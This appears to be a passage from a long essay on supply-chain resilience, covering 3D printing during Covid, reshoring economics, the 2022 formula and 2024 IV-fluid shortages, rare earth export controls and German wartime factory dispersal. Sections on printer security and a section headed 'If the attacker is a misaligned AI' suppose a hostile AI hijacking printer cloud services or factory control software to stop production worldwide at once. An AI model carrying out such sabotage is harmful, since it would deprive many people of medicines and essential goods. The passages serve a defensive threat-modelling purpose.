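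*Integrated 3D printing solution to mitigate shortages of airway consumables* describes how a regional hospital network organised the whole process in one place. Its doctors listed 33 devices that might run short and validated 26, nearly all of them parts that connect a patient to a breathing machine. They published the files in a catalogue, and 59 companies from 18 industries made 22,135 items. Output peaked ten days after the catalogue appeared. The average was about 850 copies of each validated device, well below the number at which a mould usually becomes cheaper than printing. Printers are best suited to this kind of work, which involves many kinds of part and few copies of each.

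### How quickly moulding took over

Manufacturers printed face shields until they could mould them. The German plastics company igus agreed to print shields to Prusa's design, then realised it could mould them instead. Its toolmakers used the printed prototype to build a mould in six days, and mass production began within a week, according to *How a 3D printer template became 240,000 face shields* (Burkanova, 2020) on the company's blog. Honda started with printers at five of its plants in March 2020, found that they could not produce enough, and switched to moulding. Another American group printed its first 400 mask adapters before making the same switch, according to Additive Manufacturing Media's *3D Printing and Coronavirus*. America Makes found that manufacturers who had started with printers moved to moulding or other conventional methods within a couple of months.

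Josef Prusa, the founder of Prusa Research, predicted from the start that moulding companies would be ready in two weeks, according to TechRadar's *This firm is 3D-printing medical face shields to protect frontline staff*. His company still printed and donated more than 200,000 face shields, and a later version met a European standard for protection against splashes, according to ASME's *3D Printing for Protection*.

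Printing is more useful as a stopgap the longer the mould takes to make. Suppose a print farm like Prusa's makes 4,000 shields a day from the first day, and one moulding machine starts after six days and makes 8,480 a day. The moulding machine has made more in total by the twelfth day. If the mould takes 50 days, as Sztorch and colleagues thought possible for complicated parts and inexperienced firms, the farm delivers 200,000 shields before the first moulded one and stays ahead in total until about day 95.

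Covid was an easy case for 3D printing because the virus did not damage machines, and toolmakers, power stations and the internet kept working. After an attack that destroyed toolmakers' workshops, people would depend on printers for longer, but the printers might also be short of power and plastic.

### Does printing make supply chains more resilient?

The Guelph researchers concluded that printing could raise the resilience of a supply chain by 200 percent. They compared three ways of making a car's gas pedal: using conventional methods, printing the same parts, and printing a redesigned pedal in which one piece replaces five.

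The redesign reduces the number of suppliers from eight to four. The researchers assumed that each supplier has a 90 percent chance of delivering on time, so the chance that all of them do rises from 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, to 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. The calculation is the same as for the ten-part pump, and the improvement comes from needing fewer parts.

The researchers also assumed that Saskatchewan already had spare printing capacity, which saved a 29-hour drive from the car plants, and that 94 percent of orders for the redesigned pedal would arrive complete and on time, compared with 88 percent for the conventional one. They counted lower scrap as an improvement in redundancy, although wasting less metal does not add spare capacity. Their final score measures how close each option comes to the best and worst values among the three, so the 200 percent is not a reduction in shortages. They left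 out costs and warned that printing can also lower resilience.

The comparison also left out the pedal's bearings and position sensor, which printers could not make. It included only eight of the pedal's 13 components. If each of the other five came from its own supplier with the same 90 percent reliability, the chance of having every part would be 25 percent for the conventional pedal and 39 percent for the redesigned one. Printing would still help, but at least one part would be late most of the time.

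Naghshineh and Carvalho (2024), in *Towards a practice-based framework for supply chain resilience*, sent 400 questionnaires to specialists who use printers at work in industries such as aerospace, cars and medicine, and got 60 usable replies. The specialists thought printing helped most with changing production schedules, because there is no tooling to replace, and next most with delivery times. They complained about slow output, unreliable processes, expensive machines and the work of finishing parts, and some said that changing materials meant cleaning the machine and running new tests. These are opinions from people whose careers depend on the technology, and the study did not measure an actual disruption. But the specialists were enthusiastic about printing for switching products, not for volume, which is consistent with the Covid record.

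The number of printers available in an emergency depends on how many firms find them worth owning in normal times. Arbabian (2025), in *Strategic Adoption of 3D Printing in Multi-Product Supply Chains*, modelled a manufacturer that can buy a printer to replace its conventional production. In the model, the printer earns back its price at moderate demand but not at low demand. At high demand it cannot make enough, so the manufacturer uses conventional methods.

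The first result seems to contradict the break-even formula, in which printing is cheaper at low volumes, because the two assume different starting equipment. Arbabian's manufacturer already has a conventional production line and would have to buy the printer, while the formula compares a new mould with a printer that is already there. A firm with an idle printer should use it for small orders, but small orders alone may not justify buying one.

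Arbabian also found that 3D printing can be more profitable for a manufacturer even if one of its products costs more to print. The model assumes that the manufacturer must use the same method for both of its products. In one example, the first product costs 15 units to make conventionally and 20 to print, and the second costs 30 to make conventionally. The manufacturer still prefers printing if the second product costs less than 27 to print. Firms with many products are therefore the most likely to own general-purpose printers. The model doesn't include attacks or shortages, so it can't be used to estimate how many printers a society would want for protection.

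### Spare parts

Spare parts are the most promising use of 3D printing for resilience, because people need few copies of each and a single missing part can put an expensive machine out of use. If a mould costs $20,000 and an old machine needs 20 replacement brackets a year, the mould adds $1,000 to the price of each bracket in the first year. A printed bracket costs $11. Carmakers face this problem with discontinued models, and Arbabian gives the example of BMW, which replaced production lines for older cars' parts with printing.

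Remote clinics can also use printers to replace parts between deliveries. *Point-of-Need Additive Manufacturing in Austere Arctic Environments* describes tests of a commercial printer for clinics in the far north. When a clinic evacuates a critically ill patient, the ventilator valve and drip-line clamps often go too, and the next patient may need them before new ones arrive. The researchers printed replacement valves and clamps, along with tubing connectors, gaskets, handles and a laryngoscope (the instrument for looking into the throat).

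Armed forces have the same problem in wartime. In April 2025 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Army to extend advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing, to its operational units by 2026. Companies are also printing larger metal parts. In January 2025 the American shipbuilder HII announced that it had installed a printed valve manifold, a block that directs fluid through several pipes, on the aircraft carrier *Enterprise*. Shipyards often wait a long time for castings, and printing a substitute can free them from depending on a scarce supplier.

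A printer can make a spare part only if someone has the design file. Isinnova had no drawing of the Brescia valve, so it had to measure and copy one. Some of Naghshineh and Carvalho's specialists said that worries over intellectual property kept companies from sharing designs. An owner who wants protection would have to get the files, print a sample of each part and test it while ordinary supply still works.

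### What printers still depend on

Printers need feedstock such as filament, resin or powder. A face shield frame takes 21 to 42 grams of filament, so a million frames take 21 to 42 tonnes. In 2020 a robotics teacher in Ohio queued for two hours at a supplier and was allowed to buy two spools. If each held a kilogram, a common size, that was enough for about 50 to 95 frames. Makers across the country did not know how long the shortage of protective equipment would last, so they bought as much plastic as they could, which worsened the plastic shortage. Pew Charitable Trusts' *3D Printing of Medical Equipment Can Help in the Pandemic* (2020) pointed out that printers rely on a separate supply chain, which helps until demand exceeds what that chain can deliver.

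Workshops that all buy from one plastics plant could also all lose their supply at once if that plant fails. But filament is easier to store than finished parts, since one kind can become many products. A workshop with a tonne of plastic could make about 24,000 of the heavier frames, or any mix of other parts suited to the material.

Electronics are a stricter limit on what printing can replace. A printer contains motors, heaters, sensors and a control board, most of which an ordinary plastic or metal printer cannot make. It also cannot make the circuit boards, chips and precision bearings in the products that people want to repair. For example, it can replace a pump controller's cracked casing but not its electronics. Printing therefore shifts a society's dependence from many finished parts to fewer materials and components, some of which come from the world's most concentrated industries.

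Printed parts also need finishing. Metal parts often need heat treatment and machining, which require other equipment. Plastic prints can have a rough surface with small gaps, and the American team that made mask adapters found extruded adapters so hard to sterilise that it switched to resin.

Printed parts may also be weak, because their layers may bond poorly to each other. In Sztorch and colleagues' tests, printed samples reached only 53 percent of the impact strength expected of their plastic, while moulded samples of a different plastic reached 82 percent of theirs. Such weakness could matter a great deal in a brake part, though it hardly matters in an ear saver.

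Certification takes time for good reasons. If a part can kill someone when it fails, the buyer wants evidence about the material, the machine and the settings, and a thousand small workshops would each have to provide it. An engineer who tried to develop a mask told America Makes that the FDA's rules were either too strict for the team to meet or did not exist. Liability also discourages producers. A German hospital that tested its own small printing workshop made protective equipment but could not replace N95 respirators. The research team concluded that manufacturers' legal liability for damage limited the approach.

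Skilled staff reduce all of these problems. The hospitals that used printing best in 2020 already had people who printed models for surgeons or teaching. They knew which designs were reasonable, understood the machines and had contacts among other makers. Stockpiling printers would not have given a hospital any of this. Pew Charitable Trusts' *3D Printing Can Strengthen America's Medical Supply Chain* (2022) concluded that printing could have a permanent place for certain products, such as those made for an individual patient, but that other methods might suit complex or high-volume devices better. Routinely printing patient-specific products would also keep machines and operators ready for a crisis.

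### One file, many printers

3D printing is easy to distribute because a design file can be sent anywhere in seconds. Prusa's face shield design was downloaded 250,000 times. Among the American producers in the America Makes survey, 25 percent took their designs from the NIH website and 21 percent from Thingiverse, a public library of printable objects. Bad designs spread just as quickly, and a person who altered a popular file could spoil parts in thousands of unconnected workshops.

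Firmware, the built-in software that runs a printer, can create the same dependence, because one manufacturer may supply it to many machines. Cloud services that pass on orders can too. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Additive Manufacturing as a Service* (Ivkić, Buhmann and List, 2025) describes a prototype that connects web shops to local printing firms. When a customer orders a product that has not been made yet, the service sends the design to the nearest available firm with a suitable printer. Production is local, but the designs and orders all pass through one system, which runs on Microsoft's cloud. If that system failed, the printers would still work, but their owners would get no orders through it.

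*dr0wned*, a 2017 paper by Sofia Belikovetsky and colleagues, showed that tampering with a design before it is printed can do physical damage. The team sabotaged the design of a propeller for a small drone. The printed propeller looked normal, but it broke in flight and the drone crashed. The team controlled the whole experiment and needed access to only one computer. To harm many users, an attacker would have to reach many computers, or something they all shared.

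Two later incidents involved such shared systems. In August 2023 a fault in the cloud service of Bambu Lab, a large maker of home printers, started print jobs that owners had not requested. Some machines ran unattended, and some were damaged because an earlier print was still in place. In February 2024 an unknown person exploited a security flaw in the cloud service of another maker, Anycubic, to put a warning file on customers' printers. The sender said the file had gone to more than 2.9 million machines and urged owners to disconnect them until the company fixed the flaw.

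The first incident was an accident and the second was a warning. Neither was an attempt to make dangerous parts, but they show that a person or a software error can reach a very large number of privately owned printers through a single company. A misaligned AI that wanted to cripple local production would have reason to seek this kind of access, because it could stop or corrupt the backup printers at the same time as the factories they were meant to replace.

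The most reliable defence is to run printers offline. An operator can keep tested files, the slicing software and a known version of the firmware on a computer with no internet connection, and carry files to the printer by hand. The workshop then keeps printing when the cloud service fails, but it no longer receives corrections and new designs automatically, and someone has to check whatever is brought in.

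Digital signatures make that check easier. The designer uses a secret key to produce a code for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures do not help if the original design is bad or if an intruder has stolen the key. They also do not protect a file after the printer's software has opened it, so the firmware needs the same kind of check.

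A manufacturer's control over its printers can create a new weakness. In January 2025 the printer maker Bambu Lab announced firmware that would accept certain commands only from software the company had authorised. It presented this as a security measure, but many owners objected that it would make them more dependent on the company. Bambu Lab then offered a local-network mode without the extra check, which left owners responsible for security. A workshop that has to survive the loss of its suppliers is better off if its owner holds the keys and can approve files without asking anyone else.

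The last defence is to test the parts. Workers can weigh and measure each one, scan some for hidden gaps and load a few until they break. If a corrupted file weakens every copy, breaking a single sample may reveal the problem. A quick test would miss a fault that appears only after hundreds of hours of vibration, so critical parts need longer trials before anyone installs them. Those trials take away some of printing's speed advantage, unless the workshop ran them before the emergency and kept the approved file and a sample part for comparison.

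## Whether moving production home makes supply steadier

Printers can replace a lost factory only for simple parts or small batches, so governments worried about shortages more often try to bring whole factories home. A foreign government cannot ban exports from a domestic factory, and a war at sea does not cut that factory off from its customers. But the country then depends more on events at home, where one hurricane, epidemic or power failure can stop many factories at once.

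### How imports can steady supply

Suppose a country can buy a medicine from one factory at home and another abroad, and each factory's output varies by about 10 percent around its average from year to year. If the country buys everything at home, its supply also varies by about 10 percent. If it buys half from each factory, and their outputs vary independently, good years at one partly offset bad years at the other, and total supply varies by only about 7 percent.

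More generally, let *s* be the share bought at home, *h* and *f* the variation in home and foreign output (measured as standard deviations), and *r* the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The square of the variation in total supply is

*s*²*h*² + (1 − *s*)²*f*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*rhf*

Importing a little can make supply steadier even when the foreign factory is less reliable. If home output varies by 5 percent and foreign output by 10 percent, and the two are uncorrelated, the steadiest mix is four-fifths domestic and one-fifth imported. Supply then varies by 4.5 percent instead of 5. The benefit disappears once the correlation reaches 0.5, because too many bad years abroad then coincide with bad years at home.

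### Evidence from models of world trade

Many economists used to expect trade to make incomes less steady, because it encourages countries to specialise, and a country that depends on one industry is badly hurt when that industry slumps. *Diversification Through Trade* (Caselli, Koren and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that many shocks hit all of a country's industries at once, and that trade helps against these because firms can buy from countries that are doing better.

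Caselli and colleagues built a model that includes both effects. Each country must divide its workers and machines among industries at the start of the year, before anyone knows how productive each industry will be. Once productivity is known, firms buy their inputs from whichever country is cheapest. They fitted the model to data on 25 countries and 24 sectors from 1972 to 2007, and compared the result with a world in which trade had stayed as costly as in the early 1970s. Cheaper trade reduced the volatility of national income by 36 percent on average, and by around 80 percent in the countries that benefited most. Specialisation raised volatility in just over half of the countries, but the steadying effect of buying from several countries was on average eight times larger.

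Statistical studies that directly test whether trade steadies incomes have reached different conclusions. Among those that found it does, Caselli and colleagues cite Burgess and Donaldson's research on India, which found that poor rainfall did less damage to real incomes as railways opened regions to trade. This is a reason for caution about making every village depend on its own fields.

The OECD's *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions*, a chapter of its 2025 Supply Chain Resilience Review, tests reshoring more directly. It uses a model of the world economy to compare today's trading system with one in which every country raises tariffs, subsidises domestic producers and restricts foreign sourcing. In the second system, world trade was more than 18 percent lower and world output more than 5 percent lower, and individual countries lost between 1.1 and 12.2 percent.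 According to Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*, Canada and the United Kingdom would lose more than 10 percent, India and China would lose least, and no country would gain.

The OECD then applied the same supply shocks to both systems. Output and consumption were about equally stable in both, and GDP became less stable after relocalisation in more than half of the economies. In this scenario every country turns inward at the same time and in every industry, so the results are weak evidence about one country that brings home a few critical products.

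In a related exercise, the OECD modelled production cuts in one sector at a time and traced the effects through the rest of the world economy. A shock to a foreign supplier's or customer's industry usually had an effect about a hundredth the size of the shock. Shocks to other domestic industries did more damage, because most industries still buy and sell mainly at home and have more alternatives abroad. In a small share of cases, though, the effect was more than three times as large as the shock.

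Those few cases matter most for protection against a crippling attack, and the model may miss some of them. It groups products into broad sectors and combines many raw materials, so it can wrongly treat a factory's minerals as interchangeable. Replacing a supplier can also take longer than such models allow. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, American factories owned by Japanese companies could not easily find new sources for the parts they had been importing.

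The pandemic was a different test because it hit nearly every country at once. Bonadio, Huo, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar modelled 64 countries, using the strictness of each lockdown and the share of each industry's work that people could do from home to estimate how much labour the industry lost. About a quarter of the fall in GDP came through international supply chains. Cutting those chains would not have helped most countries, because firms would have relied more on domestic suppliers, who were also under lockdown. In a country with an unusually strict lockdown, imports made the fall in GDP smaller.

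Some industries did suffer because they depended on imports. *Policies to strengthen the resilience of global value chains*, a statistical study of the same period, found that disruptions abroad hurt domestic output most when supply came from few countries. A buyer in that position could bring production home or add suppliers in other countries.

### When a home supplier is better than a second foreign one

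*Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) compares these options in a model where each firm needs one critical input. A firm can use a supplier at home, a cheaper but riskier one abroad, or one of each, and it pays a fixed cost for each supplier. Any supplier can fail on its own, for example because of a strike, and a national shock can stop all the suppliers in a country.

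In the baseline simulation, each supplier has a 70 percent chance of avoiding a disruption of its own, and each country has a 90 percent chance of staying open. A firm with one supplier can produce 63 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.9), and a firm with one supplier in each country can produce 86 percent of the time. The model does not include firms with two suppliers at home, but the same figures imply that they could produce 82 percent of the time. Most of the gain from adding a foreign supplier therefore comes from having a second supplier, not from its location. If the foreign country stayed open only 73 percent of the time, a second supplier at home would protect the firm as well as a foreign one.

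Grossman and colleagues mainly asked whether firms, left alone, choose badly enough for a government to step in. Firms may buy too little protection because they ignore part of what customers lose when a product disappears. They may also buy too much, because a firm that keeps working while its rivals are shut takes their sales, which helps the firm more than it adds to total supply. If customers are equally sensitive to price at every price, a standard assumption, the best available policy is a subsidy for having two suppliers, with no preference for domestic ones. Under other assumptions, even a tax on second suppliers can be right.

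According to the results on location, the government should support whichever country too few firms buy from. If foreign production costs about the same as domestic production but is riskier, most firms that rely on one supplier choose a domestic one without any encouragement. If home production then stops, few firms can keep working and prices soar, so the government should favour foreign suppliers. If the two countries are equally risky but foreign production is much cheaper, too many firms go abroad, and a subsidy for domestic suppliers may make sense.

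The model covers a single period and one tier of suppliers, so it leaves out stockpiles and raw materials further up the supply chain. It also values goods by what customers will pay, which may understate the importance of a product such as clean water, whose loss harms people who never bought it.

### Baby formula from one Michigan plant

Reshoring could not have solved the American infant formula shortage of 2022, because American factories already made 98 percent of the country's formula, according to The Washington Times (2022). Two companies, Abbott and Reckitt, held 42 and 38 percent of the market in 2021.

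The market was even more concentrated within each state. More than half of all formula goes to families in WIC, a federal nutrition programme for low-income mothers and young children, and each state's programme contracts with a single manufacturer in return for rebates. That manufacturer gets 84 percent of the state's market on average, according to a Federal Trade Commission report that the Cato Institute quotes. Abbott held 32 of the 70 WIC contracts, covering 45 percent of the infants in the programme, the National Academies reported.

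In February 2022, after an investigation of bacterial infections in babies, Abbott recalled several powdered formulas and stopped production at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan. The plant reopened in early June, but less than two weeks later a storm flooded it and Abbott shut it again. According to the National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024), between 18 and 70 percent of formula products were out of stock in shops at the peak that summer, and above 90 percent in several states. Those figures differ between data companies and overstate the shortage for parents who could switch brands.

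Other manufacturers increased production, some by running their plants day and night. But under the WIC contracts, they could charge the full wholesale price in states where Abbott held the contract, which gave them a reason to send formula there. States that had contracts with Abbott's competitors also ran short. Families who could find formula bought extra. In a survey of 178 families who used formula during the shortage, 20 percent had at least four weeks' supply at home.

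Imports made up part of the loss, but they took time to arrive. On 16 May, three months after the recall, the FDA said it would relax some rules for foreign formula, and days later the government began flying supplies in. Monthly imports rose from about 900 tonnes at the end of 2021 to about 3,000 tonnes at their peak. Most came from Ireland, where Abbott already had a plant registered with the FDA.

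Regulation was usually the main barrier to imports. Shipments from Ireland had been growing for months before Congress suspended the 17.5 percent tariff in July, and they had grown faster than shipments from countries that paid no tariff. The National Academies concluded that the American market had been almost completely closed to imports. A foreign factory can help in an emergency only if the regulator has accepted its product and shops can sell it, which takes preparation.

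The tariff returned in January 2023. A law passed in December 2022 requires formula makers to plan for the loss of a plant, for instance with alternative sites, suppliers or stock. The government launched Operation Stork Speed in March 2025. It encourages new companies to enter the market, according to FDA's *Information for Infant Formula Manufacturers and Retailers*. A plant run by a second company would protect parents better than moving more production home.

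### Hospital fluids from one North Carolina plant

Intravenous fluids are sterile salt or sugar water that hospitals use to hydrate patients and deliver drugs. They are cheap and heavy, so manufacturers tend to make them near their customers. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory at North Cove, North Carolina, that produced around 1.5 million bags of fluid a day, about 60 percent of the American supply.

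Baxter cut many hospitals to 40 percent of their usual orders for the most common fluids, and some hospitals postponed operations. Within two weeks the FDA allowed Baxter to import bags from its own plants in Canada, China, Ireland and the United Kingdom. The North Carolina factory restarted its first production line about five weeks after the flood and returned to its earlier output in early 2025. The FDA did not declare the shortage of saline bags over until August 2025, more than ten months after the storm.

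The shortage could easily have been worse. Less than two weeks after Helene, Hurricane Milton approached Daytona Beach, Florida, where another manufacturer, B. Braun, made much of the rest of the country's supply. The government helped B. Braun move more than 60 truckloads of finished bags out of the storm's path, and the plant escaped serious damage. The two domestic factories belonged to different companies, but they were in the same region and exposed to the same hurricane season.

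Imports arrived much sooner than in the formula shortage. The FDA acted within days, and Baxter already had foreign factories making similar products. Baxter's imports show the value of having plants in several countries, although an attack on a company's computer systems might reach all of them.

A supporter of reshoring could fairly reply that these cases are evidence against concentrating production, not against producing at home. Three domestic plants in different regions would have prevented either shortage. But a policy that only rewards companies for producing at home gives them no reason to build three plants. As the cancer drug example showed, a manufacturer can lose money on a second source even when the extra cost is small, and saline sells for very little.

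### Rivals who cut off supply on purpose

The case for domestic production is stronger when a foreign government might stop supplies deliberately. China makes around nine-tenths of the world's rare earth magnets, which are powerful magnets used in electric motors, missiles and robot joints. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had stopped a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets.

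Exports recovered after the two governments reached a truce. In October China announced wider controls that also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, then suspended them for a year as part of a new deal. The April licensing rules stayed in force.

A deliberate cut-off differs from a hurricane in ways that favour reshoring. The government imposing it can choose the product that customers will find hardest to replace and keep the restriction in place for as long as it is useful. Heavier dependence also makes it more tempting to threaten a cut-off. Grossman and colleagues review older research on embargoes, including a 1976 model by Bhagwati and Srinivasan in which a disruption becomes more likely as the volume of trade grows. Each importer in the model adds to everyone's risk without taking that into account, and a tariff can correct this.

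The OECD found that, among products that countries import from very few sources, China was the largest supplier in 30 percent of cases in the early 2020s, up from 5 percent in the late 1990s. China in turn relies on Japan, the United States and the European Union for many of the products it imports from few sources, including some advanced manufactured goods, so cutting off supplies can bring retaliation.

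Instead of moving production home, a country can buy from more countries. In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China restricted rare earth shipments to Japan, which got about 90 percent of its supply from China. Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian company that mines in Australia and refines in Malaysia, and over the following decade reduced China's share to about 60 percent.

The United States has put more emphasis on production at home. In July 2025 the Department of Defense agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs a large rare earth mine in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. MP Materials will build a second American magnet factory, due to start in 2028. Ford's plant ran short of magnets within weeks of the controls, so the country needs a stock of magnets to cover the three years the factory will take to build.

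Protecting one small industry like this costs far less than relocalising everything, which would cost five percent of world output, or more than $5 trillion a year. The magnet programme could cost more than the initial $400 million, because the government may have to pay the difference when market prices are low, but it would still be thousands of times cheaper. The OECD's results are a good argument against moving all production home, but they have little bearing on a programme of this size.

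The 2026 Gulf conflict disrupted shipping and energy supplies, and it also showed that several foreign suppliers can be disrupted at the same time. Before the war, about a fifth of the oil the world used passed through the Strait of Hormuz. A country that buys fuel from both Kuwait and Qatar has two suppliers, but both ship through that strait. Moving production home does not remove this risk if the factories run on imported fuel. A country with its own oil, nuclear or solar power is better placed to keep factories running, although an oil shortage still raises prices there.

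### Bringing home only the last step

Governments and companies often begin reshoring with final assembly, which employs many people and takes place close to customers. This can add little resilience. In the earlier example of a water pump with ten parts, each part was available 90 percent of the time. If assembly is also available 90 percent of the time, the factory can deliver pumps on about 31 percent of days. Moving assembly to a domestic plant that is available 99 percent of the time raises that only to 35 percent, because the ten parts still cause most of the stoppages.

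Moving one step of production home can leave a country dependent on steps that remain abroad. Until April 2025, MP Materials sent much of the rare earth concentrate from its California mine to China for refining. The United States had a mine and carmakers, but the steps between them were largely in China. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona, but in 2025 those that needed the most advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, still had to be sent to Taiwan. Ukraine's drone makers assemble their products at home but have relied heavily on Chinese parts.

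Infant formula factories also depend on distant suppliers. Manufacturers told the National Academies that they had trouble getting sunflower oil after Russia invaded Ukraine, a major producer, and that they worried about how few companies make the vitamin mixes. Neither problem caused the 2022 shortage, but losing the supply of vitamin mixes could stop production of several brands at once.

Tariffs can make domestic production harder for the same reason. In 2025 the United States raised its tariffs to their highest level in decades, partly to bring factories back, and set tariffs of up to 50 percent on steel and aluminium. The metal tariffs protect domestic steelmakers but raise costs for every factory that buys metal. American manufacturing employment fell over the year. This evidence is early, since a new factory takes years to plan and build, and other economic conditions also affected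 hiring. Still, it suggests that a government that wants more domestic factories should be careful about taxing the things those factories need.

### If the attacker is a misaligned AI

Grossman and colleagues assume that countrywide shocks strike each country independently, and the benefits that Caselli and colleagues found depend on countries not having their bad years together. A hostile AI could make bad years coincide by breaking into control software that factories use in many countries and stopping production in all of them on the same day. In the medicine example, buying half at home and half abroad reduces the variation in supply from 10 to 7 percent if the two factories' outputs are uncorrelated. If the correlation rises to 0.5, the variation is nearly 9 percent, and if the factories always fail together, importing does not reduce it.

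Reshoring would not help against that attack either, because the domestic factory would run the same software. A defender would gain more from having two factories with different control systems, wherever they are, or one factory that workers can run by hand.

Location matters more if the attack cuts transport or communications between countries, or if governments respond by keeping scarce goods for themselves. In April 2020 the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports because of the pandemic, and many of the restrictions covered masks and other medical supplies. Trade models in which firms always buy from the cheapest working supplier leave out such restrictions, so they overestimate how much foreign backup suppliers would help in a worldwide attack and underestimate how much domestic ones would.

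An AI would also choose its targets, whereas the models average the effects of thousands of possible shocks, most of which do little damage because firms can adjust. An attacker looking for the worst cases would pick something like the North Cove factory, or one of the few sectors where the OECD found that damage grew as it spread. A defender can learn almost nothing from the 36 percent reduction in volatility about how many such targets exist. Caselli and colleagues left shocks to single large firms for future research, and noted that trade could increase volatility if it makes those firms more important.

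Mutual dependence may restrain an AI less than it restrains a government. China had exports to lose when it restricted magnets, and it negotiated. Once a misaligned AI had secured its own chips and electricity, losing ordinary trade might not matter to it. It might also be willing to continue an attack after the losses would have made any government stop. The OECD found that disruptions usually have larger effects across economies when they last long enough for workers and capital to move, so a long attack could do more harm than the short interruptions that firms usually plan for.

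The economic cost of reshoring also matters for defence, because a country that gave up 5 or 10 percent of its income to make everything at home would have less to spend on stocks, repair crews and protection for its power grid. It could instead use some of that money to keep approved suppliers in several countries and a small domestic plant for the few products whose loss would be crippling. The plant would need its own stock of imported ingredients, and managers would have to run it often enough to know that it worked.

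## What dispersed factories did under bombardment

The closest evidence on how well dispersal works against an opponent who chooses targets comes from Germany and Japan in the Second World War and Ukraine since 2022, where manufacturers spread out production to escape attack. Japan's attempt went worst, and Ukraine's has so far gone best.

Most of the evidence on Germany comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, set up in late 1944. Its investigators followed the Allied armies, inspected several hundred plants and cities, and found German records and figures. But they were judging their own side's campaign, and many of the officials they questioned were trying to shift the blame for Germany's defeat.

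### The ball-bearing raids

In 1943 about half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. War production needed a steady supply of bearings, so Allied planners believed they had found a chokepoint.

On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers severely damaged the plants at Schweinfurt, and in September they made only 35 percent of their earlier output. On 14 October another 228 bombers attacked, and the Germans shot down 62. The Americans could not sustain such losses, so they stopped flying that deep into Germany without fighter escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

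The raids had no measurable effect on essential war production, according to the Survey's summary report, reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945). Aircraft factories had large stocks of bearings, engineers redesigned equipment to use other types, and undamaged plants increased their output. Officials also began to disperse the industry. Most machine tools at Schweinfurt survived, even in buildings that were destroyed. By the autumn of 1944, bearing production was back to its pre-raid level. Dispersal was only one of several remedies, and the four-month pause in the raids gave them all time to work.

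### How Germany spread out its aircraft industry

German planners had prepared for air raids before the war. The Air Ministry limited most new aircraft factory buildings to about 75,000 square feet, so a plant consisted of several buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. Firms usually made each part in at least two places. Most plants also worked a single shift, and the Survey estimated that they could have made at least twice as much.

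In 1942 the German Air Ministry finished a plan to disperse the whole aircraft industry, but the High Command disliked it because it was defensive, and industrialists thought it would be expensive. Germany did not order general dispersal until February 1944, after American bombers with fighter escorts had attacked aircraft plants for several days in a row.

Germany then planned to spread its 27 large aircraft works over 729 small plants, according to Saur, the official in charge of the emergency Fighter Staff, who described the programme to interrogators. Some accounts report this as what Germany actually did, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) puts the number of small plants in use at the end of the war at about 300. Gilbert's *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946) gives a similar figure, 329 sites, for the moves of March and April 1944.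 Makers of aircraft engines also spread 51 plants over 249 locations.

Before moving, a plant usually ran extra shifts to build up a stock of parts. The authorities then ordered its workers to the new sites, where the company ran the workshops as branches. The plan was to have several sources for every part and subassembly.

Having several firms make the same part helped when bombers destroyed a plant at Posen that was the aircraft maker Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies for its fighter. The committee coordinating the fighter's production sent identical tails from two other firms' reserves while the Posen work restarted elsewhere. The tails fitted because all the firms set up their jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly, from the same master jigs.

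Messerschmitt, another aircraft maker, hid some of its workshops in forests. At Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 people assembled wings, noses and tails for the Me 262 jet fighter in wooden buildings with green roofs under the trees. The finished jets took off from the motorway. Allied photo interpreters noticed the motorway runway, and fighters destroyed many jets parked beside it, but nobody found the forest factories.

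Other plants went underground. Messerschmitt gave the Survey a comparison of two sites.

| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Working area | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 of a planned 45,000 sq ft |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, and still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 marks | 4,076,000 marks |
| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Working time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | None |

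Working space cost about 13 times as much per square foot underground as on the surface. Rock also did not protect a plant's power lines and roads. Daimler-Benz moved some engine production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp damaged the machines and the power failed whenever bombs hit local power stations. In March 1945 a raid on a nearby railway bridge damaged the mine's power cables, water supply and access road but did little damage to the tunnels. Company officials concluded that an underground plant needed its own power, water, forge and foundry.

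Concentration camp prisoners dug and worked in many of these tunnels, and thousands of them died at the largest complex, near Nordhausen.

### What dispersal cost

Dispersed plants needed about 20 percent more workers, according to Frydag, who directed the industry's main aircraft committee. The extra workers moved materials, inspected parts and followed up on late deliveries. In the summer of 1943 the industry produced about 1.5 pounds of airframe per worker per day. A year later, after the Fighter Staff had introduced a 72-hour week, it produced only 1.4.

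Germany did not have enough experienced managers and inspectors for hundreds of sites. Each design change had to reach many workshops, and shorter production runs reduced efficiency. Every new plant also needed jigs, and the toolmakers who made them were also replacing jigs that bombs had destroyed. The Survey thought the shortage of tools partly explained why output fell short of its schedule in the second half of 1944.

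Junkers, a maker of aircraft and engines, reported spending about 50 million marks on dispersal. Moving its engine production into the Nordhausen tunnels set output back by three months.

Dispersal made it harder to keep parts consistent. Master jigs had to travel between plants so that workers could check their own jigs against them, and this became more difficult as the railways failed. Goering, the head of the air force, complained that landing-gear wheels sometimes did not match. But the Survey found no conclusive evidence that production problems had reduced the aircraft's performance by more than 5 to 10 percent.

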